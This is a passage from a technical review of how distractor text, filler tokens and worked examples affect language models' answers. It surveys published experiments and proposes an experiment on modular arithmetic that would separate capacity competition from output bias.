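| Irrelevant true statement | +0.09 | +0.08 | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random word | +0.22 | +0.16 | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

In the fit to the Cerebras-GPT models, entrainment from a random word is about 1.65 times as strong in a model ten times as large, while entrainment from a false statement is less than half as strong.

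Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The claim about irrelevant words is true of the logits but misleading about the answers. With a random word in the prompt, the right answer was about 250 times as likely as that word in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as likely in the largest. The largest model copies the word more strongly, but its better factual recall outweighs this.

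We can learn little about capacity from these results, because the right answer lost hardly any support. In both families, an irrelevant sentence or random word changed the right answer's logit by less than 0.5 at every size, and usually raised it. In Pythia-6.9B, an irrelevant sentence raised it by 0.38, whereas in the study of intrusion heads it fell by 0.53 in the same model. Whether the logit rises or falls evidently depends on the choice of facts and sentences.

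Newer models show a different trend for false statements. Liu and Chu measured the entrainment of whole sentences in 20 models from four families. It generally fell as models grew, but rose slightly for false statements. The measures differ, which may explain the disagreement. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word is false, so an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects the other words.

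Comparing models of different sizes is a weak test of any of the three senses. A larger model has more layers, wider vectors and different weights, so an improvement could come from the architecture or from what the model learned.

### Different training for the same network

Training is a better test because it can change the weights without changing the architecture. Liu and Chu cite 2023 work by Yoran and others on the need to explicitly make models robust to irrelevant retrieved passages. The GSM-DC experiments are a cleaner test. Training with many distractors prevented most of the damage in an otherwise identical network, so the architecture was not the limit in that setting.

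Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, has a similar effect even when nobody designs it to resist distractors. Liu and Chu compared three models before and after it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost when a sentence came before a factual question:

| Model | True sentence about something else: before → after tuning | False sentence about the question: before → after tuning |
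|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.4 → 6.6 | 27.8 → 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 → 6.2 | 57.0 → 23.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 → gain of 0.6 | 29.3 → 16.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B gives the fairest comparison because its accuracy without an added sentence was almost the same before and after tuning (79.4% and 79.2%). Tuning removed about four-fifths of the drop in accuracy caused by adding a true sentence, so at most the remaining fifth could be due to a limit of the architecture.

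Tuning brought this improvement without reducing entrainment. Showing the model a sentence raised that sentence's log-probability by 2.11 per token before tuning and 2.14 after, so a weaker tendency to copy can't explain the improvement. The untuned model may often have failed to produce an answer at all. It had learned only to continue text, and after a statement and a question it may have continued with something other than an answer, which the scoring would count as wrong. If so, part of the original loss came from neither a shortage of capacity nor a preference for the shown words.

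Tuning didn't help in every case. When the added sentence was the model's own earlier answer, tuned Gemma-2-9B lost 27.6 points, while the untuned version lost nothing.

If a network can be retrained to withstand distractors, its architecture has enough capacity for the task. This doesn't rule out competition for capacity in the original model, though. Retraining may have worked by teaching the network to use less capacity on distractors. Before retraining, the network may have lacked capacity for the task because it was processing text that it hadn't learned to skip.

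### Extra positions as extra computation

In several experiments, adding meaningless tokens to a prompt has helped models, which could not happen if every token used up some of a fixed resource.

The earliest clear case of extra tokens helping is a small, four-layer network that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained from scratch in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The network had to decide whether any three items in a list of three-digit strings cancel out, meaning the digits in each place add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 274, 513 and 323 cancel out because each place adds up to 10. With lists of 12 strings, the network was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing. It was right 100% of the time with a row of dots before the answer, even though the version without dots had trained for five times as many passes through the data.

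The dots work because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Twelve strings form 66 pairs, and one layer can add up a different pair at each dot. The next layer can check whether any string in the list cancels that sum. At the answer position, the network then only has to check whether a match was found at any dot. Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held partial results by freezing a trained network and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

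This extra computation happens in parallel. The number of layers limits how many steps can each depend on the one before, and dots, unlike written reasoning, don't raise that limit. In (77 + 56) − (35 × 23 + 8), for example, the model can compute 77 + 56 and 35 × 23 at the same time, but it can't add the 8 until it has the product.

The network also had to learn to use the dots. It succeeded when half of its training data spelled out the sums of the pairs. When it was trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. Training on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help in eight of nine runs. The architecture and the prompts were the same, so whether extra positions helped here depended on the weights.

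### Filler and repeated questions in recent models

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, and Pfau and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to benefit. Later models do benefit, without any special training that we know of. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, after either a count such as "1 2 3" or several copies of the problem. One set contained generated arithmetic and the other 907 fairly easy competition problems:

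| Model | Arithmetic alone | Count to 100 | 10 copies | Competition alone | Count to 300 | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
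| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

The extra tokens seem to help, rather than the instruction in the prompt that the filler gives the model extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. When the prompt described filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as normal. With the numbers labelled "distractor tokens" in the prompt, it was 51.1%, as high as with the original wording. Three hundred words of meaningless Latin worked as well as counting.

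Repeating the problem, unlike adding filler, lets the model process each word of the problem again with access to the whole first copy. In that first copy, causal masking prevents the model from using later words when it processes earlier ones. This may be why GPT-5.2 gained 8 points on arithmetic from copies and almost nothing from filler that counts upward.

For the models that gained, these results refute the idea that capacity is constant across prompts, at least if capacity means how much the model can work out before it answers. But extra tokens can also hurt performance. Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 58.7% to 55.5% when the count went up to 1,000. In experiments by Du and colleagues, 25,000 or more spaces seriously hurt performance, although those prompts were far longer and the models were older.

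Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point drop on arithmetic is harder to explain. Length can't be the reason, because counting to 300 raised the model's score on competition problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 types of filler. On multiplication problems that the model usually got right, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it to nearly zero. A list of colours is no harder to process than a list of Fibonacci numbers, so a shortage of capacity is probably not the cause. The model may have kept listing colours, which would be a bias toward a pattern in the prompt.

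Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* estimates that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the math problems that take a strong school competitor about 3.5 minutes, and that this time horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own guesses, so the trend is more useful than the 3.5-minute figure.

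### What the filler positions hold

Greenblatt's tests show that filler helps, but not how. To find out, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The largest gains came on chains of simple equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected, because causal masking prevents those positions from attending to the question.

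The attention measurements are evidence against equating lost attention with lost ability. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from DeepSeek V3's answer position went to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4% at the same layer, and 13% to 18% went to the filler, yet the answers improved. The filler positions had already attended to the question, so the necessary information could reach the answer position through them.

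Some intermediate results were readable at the filler positions. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first appeared in the early positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. A shortage of capacity should do the most damage at that step.

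Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on what the filler positions hold. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced what later positions read from the filler in one question with the matching material from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer 13% of the time, so the answer depends only partly on the filler.

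### A cost per token and a cost per demand

Suppose an extra token gives the model an amount $s$ of useful processing, costs $c$ because it dilutes attention or adds distance, and needs an amount $d$ of processing for its own content. Its net effect on the main task is then

$$s - c - d$$

Filler needs almost no processing, so $d$ is close to zero, and the gains show that $s$ is larger than $c$ for the first few hundred tokens in the models that benefit. So not every extra token does net harm. A passage that makes the model keep a running total could still do harm, because the total may occupy positions or heads that would otherwise have been used for the question. These experiments don't measure $d$ for such passages, because none of them required a second task at the filler positions.

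The same reasoning explains why a distractor is worse for accuracy before the question than after it. The model can't use the distractor's positions to work on a question it hasn't read yet, so $s$ is zero and only the harmful effects remain. It also means that filler after the question is not a neutral control. If filler raises accuracy by 6 points and a demanding passage of equal length leaves it unchanged, the passage may have used up capacity, or it may just have been less useful as working space.

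### Thousands of examples

Worked examples add far more text than any of these fillers, and they give the model content to process. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to a few thousand examples. The models sorted short texts into as many as 151 categories, such as types of request from bank customers. With a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and on some tasks accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples. A thousand of the banking examples take up about 27,000 tokens. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off much earlier on the one task they were tested on, and part of their gain came from learning which category names were valid.

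Examples carry information, so if accuracy rises as more are added, that shows only that they helped more than they hurt. In a more revealing test, the researchers divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The final question could still attend to everything. With blocks of 50 examples, accuracy on the banking task was 95% of what it was with unrestricted attention, and the other tasks gave similar results. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy fell to almost zero.

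An example therefore needs only a few neighbours when the model encodes it. The model can encode a long list in small, nearly separate pieces, and adding more does little harm to the existing ones. Bertsch and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes when the model reaches the question and picks out the examples that resemble it. Results on the banking task support this. Choosing examples by keyword search instead of at random raised the score by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500, when the random set was likely to contain something similar anyway. If these prompts strain any resource, they probably do so when the model processes the question, not when it encodes the list.

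The order of the examples can matter more than their number. Grouping 1,169 examples in a prompt by category, with the text otherwise unchanged, lowered accuracy on one task by 25.7 points. The researchers suggest that grouping hurts because examples need neighbours from other categories. Recency bias could also explain the drop, because a grouped list ends with a long run of one label. Calibration could help distinguish between these explanations, because it should undo much of a recency bias.

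## An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of the experiments described so far compares filler, biasing examples and a second task on the same problems at the same length. The design proposed below would make that comparison using published methods. It has not been run, so this section can only give predictions.

### The main task

The main task is arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. Each problem has a starting number and one to six operations, such as "Start with 9. Multiply by 4, add 5, multiply by 7." The running results are 3, 8 and 1, so the answer is 1. Each operation uses the previous result, and the model must answer without writing out any steps.

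The possible answers are the numbers 0 to 10. If all starting numbers are equally common and no problem multiplies by 0, the answers are equally common too, and guessing will be right 9% of the time. Mixing multiplication with addition prevents the model from simply adding up the numbers. The model should be open-weight, with a single token for every number up to 99, so that researchers can read the logits of all 11 answers. They should use only the problem lengths at which the model does clearly better than guessing when there is no prefix.

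### Four prefixes of equal length

Each problem appears once on its own and once after each of four prefixes of, say, 300 tokens:

| Prefix | Content |
|---|---|
| Filler | Neutral words, repeated |
| Examples with a possible answer | Solved questions such as "A box holds 2 pens. How many pens does it hold? Answer: 2" |
| Examples with an impossible answer | The same questions with 42 in place of 2 |
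| Side computation | Rules such as "red leads to grey", and a request to follow four of them from a given colour |

All the examples in one prompt have the same answer, and each number from 0 to 10 is used as that answer in different prompts. The examples are deliberately unlike the main problems, because similar ones could cause item confusion. Gupta and colleagues tested models on analogies governed by a hidden rule. With the number of distractors fixed, accuracy was 52.3% when the distractors came from another subject and 21.0% when they came from the same subject but followed a different rule.

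The model always replies with a number and then a colour. The first three prefixes state the colour, so the model has to work it out only in the side computation. Dai and Fan used a similar control in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, but their models wrote the side answer first. Asking for the number first keeps the model from writing extra text before the main answer.

Output bias predicts that the examples with a possible answer will do extra harm, while capacity competition predicts that the side computation will. A pure length effect would make all four prefixes equally harmful. If both sets of examples do more harm than filler, item confusion is a likely cause, since both contain numbers the model could mistake for part of the problem.

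### Two scores for each problem

Because accuracy alone can't separate the explanations, the experiment needs two scores, both measured against the average logit of the wrong answers that the examples never showed, $\bar\ell_{\text{unshown}}$:

$$s = \ell_{\text{right}} - \bar\ell_{\text{unshown}}, \qquad b = \ell_{\text{shown}} - \bar\ell_{\text{unshown}}$$

Here $s$ is the right answer's lead, and $b$ is the pull of the shown answer. Output bias raises $b$ without changing $s$, while capacity competition lowers $s$. For prefixes that show no possible answer, $b$ is the pull of the number that the examples would have shown for the same problem.

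When the right answer isn't the shown one, nine unshown wrong answers remain. If these are equally likely, the probability of the right answer is

$$p = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^b + 9}$$

### Difficulty, priority and position

The first of three further manipulations is to vary the number of steps in the main task. Capacity competition predicts that the loss in log-odds grows faster with the number of steps than it would if the harm per step were constant.

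The second is priority, which researchers would vary by giving the side computation with four different instructions: treat both answers as equally important, favour the number, favour the colour, or ignore the colour rules and report a colour stated in the instruction. If the two tasks share a scarce resource, favouring the number should make the number answers more accurate and the colour answers less accurate. Output bias gives no reason to expect this trade-off. But a model may be unable to shift its effort on request, so finding no trade-off would be weaker evidence than finding one.

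The third is whether the distractor comes before or after the question. Because of causal masking, a distractor that follows the question can't change how the model processes the question, but the model could use the distractor's positions to process the question as well as the distractor. Capacity competition therefore predicts a larger gap between filler and the side computation when they follow the question.

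Researchers have to compare each distractor with filler in the same place, because filler after a question can raise accuracy. Redwood Research also found this effect for multi-step questions.

Six problem lengths, two positions and seven versions of the distractor make 84 combinations, and the six lengths without a distractor bring the total to 90. With 400 problems in each, the experiment needs 36,000 short replies. If the change in $s$ varied between problems with a standard deviation of 2, its average in each combination would have a standard error of 0.1. Each prefix should also have many wordings, so that one unusual wording can't produce a false effect.

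### Two invented outcomes

All the numbers in this part are invented. Suppose that with no prefix, $s$ is 6 on two-step problems, 4 on four-step problems and 3 on six-step problems, while $b$ is 0. Suppose also that every prefix lowers $s$ by 0.3 because of its length.

In the first outcome, examples with a possible answer raise $b$ to 3.5 at every length, and nothing else happens. In the second, the examples cause no bias, but the side computation lowers $s$ by a further 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2 on two-, four- and six-step problems. The table gives the probability of the right answer on problems where it isn't the shown one:

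| Prefix (invented results) | Bias: 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | Capacity: 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 84.5% | 66.8% | 97.6% | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Filler | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| Examples, possible answer | 87.6% | 49.0% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| Examples, impossible answer | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
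| Side computation | 96.8% | 80.2% | 59.8% | 94.8% | 54.9% | 14.2% |

Accuracy falls more on longer problems in both outcomes. Compared with filler, the bias lowers accuracy by 9, 31 and 34 percentage points as problems get longer, and the capacity shortage lowers it by 2, 25 and 46. However, the bias lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.44 at every length, while the shortage lowers them by 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2.

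The rise from 0.5 to 2.2 also has to reflect greater harm per step. If each problem is treated as a series of independent steps that must all succeed, the side computation lowers each step's log-odds of success by 0.49 on two-step problems and by 1.46 on six-step problems. These two figures would be equal if the harm per step were the same and the longer problems only had more steps.

Calibration would also separate the outcomes. In the first, subtracting 3.5 from the logit of the shown answer brings accuracy on six-step problems back up from 26.1% to 59.8%. In the second, accuracy stays at 14.2% because there is no bias toward the shown answer to subtract. The bias in the first outcome would also help on six-step problems where the shown answer is right, raising that answer's probability from 59.8% to 98.0%. A shortage of capacity would not explain this gain.

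### Looking for the lost result inside the model

If the model gets the example problem wrong after a side computation, researchers could check whether it ever computed the first running result, 3. They could train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a value from the model's internal vectors, and test it on problems not used to train it.

In Gong's study of the N-back task, the errors of 15 pretrained models were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match a neighbour of the right position. In 2-back, the median model's preference ranked a true match above a lure only 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. A probe of the same model's vectors ranked them correctly almost every time, and it identified 95% of the lures that models had mistaken for matches. Gong concludes that the models had located the information but made little use of it.

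A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan could read a running count from the vector at the final position, but changing the count there almost never changed the answer. When they changed it at every counted item's position, from the middle layers onward, the answer changed in three models.

The proposed experiment therefore also needs a causal test. If the problem starts with 8 instead of 9, the first result is 10 instead of 3, and the final answer is 6 instead of 1. Researchers can take the vectors that hold the first result in this changed problem and patch them into the model's run on the original. If the model uses those vectors, its answer should move from 1 toward 6.

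| First running result | Effect of patching it | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readable after the distractor | Same as without a distractor | This step is intact, which fits output bias if the later steps are intact too |
| Missing, mainly on problems the model gets wrong | Putting the right result back restores the answer | The distractor disrupted this step, as capacity competition predicts |
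| Readable after the distractor | Weaker than without a distractor | The model has the result but fails to use it |

The last row fits item confusion, but a shortage at a later step could also produce it. Gong's interventions suggest a way to tell the two apart. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 tests. Removing random information of the same dimension did not help. In the proposed experiment, researchers could remove the information about colours from the side computation's positions. If the right answer's lead recovers, that information was interfering with it. If the lead doesn't recover, the side computation itself may have been the cause.

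The remaining internal test targets attention heads that copy words from the prompt. Researchers would identify these heads on a separate set of problems, then block their attention to the examples. If output bias is the whole explanation, this should remove the pull $b$ and leave $s$ unchanged. Blocking the same number of random heads in the same layers should have a much smaller effect.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

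If capacity is limited, more of the right resource should raise the limit. Comparing pretrained models of different sizes can't show which resource that is. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* reports that the number of pairings small models could recall grew roughly as the 0.82 power of their parameter count. But on a coarser measure that included larger models, Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed between 3 and 6 pairings.

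Training small networks from scratch avoids this problem. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes how to do this for arithmetic modulo 11, using a three-layer transformer with about 2.5 million parameters. The training text contains the problem, the first few steps of the solution, and the answer. The number of written steps can be reduced to zero, in which case the network has to answer immediately, as the main task requires.

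A network of that size has a width of roughly 256. Researchers could train versions of it, varying the width, number of heads and number of layers one at a time. In the usual design, doubling the number of heads halves the size of each, so they should keep head size fixed. They should train every version on all four prefixes, since a network may fail on an unfamiliar prefix for reasons unrelated to capacity.

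The experiment measures the breaking point, which is the number of steps at which accuracy, corrected for guessing, falls to one half. A side computation that competes for capacity should lower the breaking point. If widening the network makes this drop smaller, the limited resource is probably room in the residual stream, and if adding heads does, it is probably attention heads. The drop has to be measured relative to filler, because a wider network may get better at everything. Doubling the width also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so a network with four times as many layers at the original width would be a useful control.

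There is a specific prediction for depth. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates how many reasoning steps a sufficiently wide transformer with $L$ layers can take in one pass. The maximum lies between

$$2^{L-1}-1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

This gives 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 7 to 13 for four. If modular arithmetic followed the same rule, the three-layer network would fail on six-step problems with or without a distractor, and adding a fourth layer would be enough to solve them. The side computation can run in the same layers as the main task, so it shouldn't reduce the number of steps the network can handle unless the two compete for width or heads. The rule comes from a symbolic task, though, and a step of arithmetic may need more than one layer.

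Training also adds noise to the results. In the experiments with pairings, doubling the number of pairings multiplied the training time of successful runs by about 4 to 6. Some runs never learned the task, and success varied far more between random starting points than chance would explain. Researchers should therefore train many copies of each version, continue until accuracy stops improving, and count the runs that fail. Otherwise a wide network that only learns faster could look like it has more capacity. They should also publish the whole accuracy curve, since reporting only a single breaking point can make a gradual decline look sudden.

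### What could mislead

The prefixes differ in more than the demand they are meant to add. Colour rules may be harder to read than a question about pens, even if the model does nothing with them. Telling the model to ignore the rules serves as a control for this. The idea comes from Emura and Sugawara, who based their experiment on the operation span task, in which people check sums while memorising words. The control is imperfect because a model may follow the rules even when told to ignore them, which would make the side computation look less harmful than it is.

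The side computation also has to be easy enough that the model usually gets the colour right. Otherwise, researchers can't assume that it did the work. They should choose a number of moves that the model follows correctly about 90% of the time when that is its only task. They should keep every trial in the analysis, including those with a wrong colour, so that any trade-off between the two tasks remains visible.

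A pretrained model might avoid competition by waiting to look up the colour until after it has written the number. Finding the colour in the model's vectors just before it writes the number would be evidence against this. For a stricter control, researchers can train small transformers in which the position that outputs the colour cannot attend to the side text. If the side text comes before the question, the network then has to carry the colour through the question's positions, where it also does the arithmetic.

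Blocking an attention head from attending to the examples also increases its attention to the question. Subtracting only the examples' contribution to the head's output, as Kukreja and colleagues did with irrelevant paragraphs, would therefore test output bias more cleanly.

Probes create two problems. A probe trained on prompts without a prefix might fail after one because the model represents the same number slightly differently, so each prefix needs its own probe. A classifier can also detect that a prompt contains a second task without detecting any shortage of capacity. Gupta and colleagues trained one to recognise what they call extraneous load, the burden that comes from how a prompt presents a task. It distinguished prompts with and without a side task almost perfectly. Yet accuracy on arithmetic problems was 88.5% with one of the side tasks, remembering three words, and 88.3% without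 it.

Bias and a shortage of capacity may also occur together. In the invented six-step problems, accuracy with filler is 59.8%. The bias alone lowers it by 34 percentage points, and the shortage alone lowers it by 46. Together they lower it by 56 points, to 3.8%. This is less than the 80-point sum of the separate losses, so there is no unique way to divide the combined loss between them. The scores $s$ and $b$ still measure the two changes separately.

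Even those scores can mislead if examples that end in 2 make the model favour 1 and 3 as well, because the right answer's lead then appears to shrink. Comparing answers close to the number in the examples with those further away would reveal the problem.

### Which parts researchers have already tested

Several studies have filled parts of this design, usually with a different main task:

| Part of the design | Closest published tests | What they leave open |
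|---|---|---|
| Filler | Du and colleagues, who also masked it | Whether a demanding text of equal length does more harm |
| Possible and impossible answers | Shi and colleagues, who varied the size of an irrelevant number | The effect on each answer's logit |
| Side computation | Dai and Fan; Emura and Sugawara; Gupta and colleagues | Immediate answers, with the main answer first |
| Number of steps | GSM-DC, which varied steps and distractors | The effect without written reasoning |
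| Priority | None of the studies described here | Whether the two tasks trade off |
| Before or after the question | Kukreja and colleagues, with recalled facts | The effect with a side computation |
| Internal results | Gong; Dai and Fan | Whether a side computation removes them |
| Small transformers | Gong; *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* | Whether width, heads or depth lowers the cost of a second task |

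Gupta and colleagues come closest on the order of the answers. They put a side task before sets of problems and asked for its result at the end of the reply, after the main answer. The tasks were to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply two numbers such as 34 and 26. These are the averages for five open-weight models:

| Main task | No side task | Remembering | Counting | Multiplying |
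|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of events | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

On the arithmetic problems, counting and multiplying did harm while remembering did not, as capacity competition would predict if remembering three words takes little work. But the harm was not greater on harder tasks. Multiplying reduced accuracy by about 0.74 log-odds on the chains, where the models were most accurate, compared with 0.28 on the arithmetic problems and 0.26 on the analogies. The difference between tasks is within the margin of error, and the three tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty. The models could also do some of their work in a brief written explanation before the main answer, which the proposed experiment would not allow.
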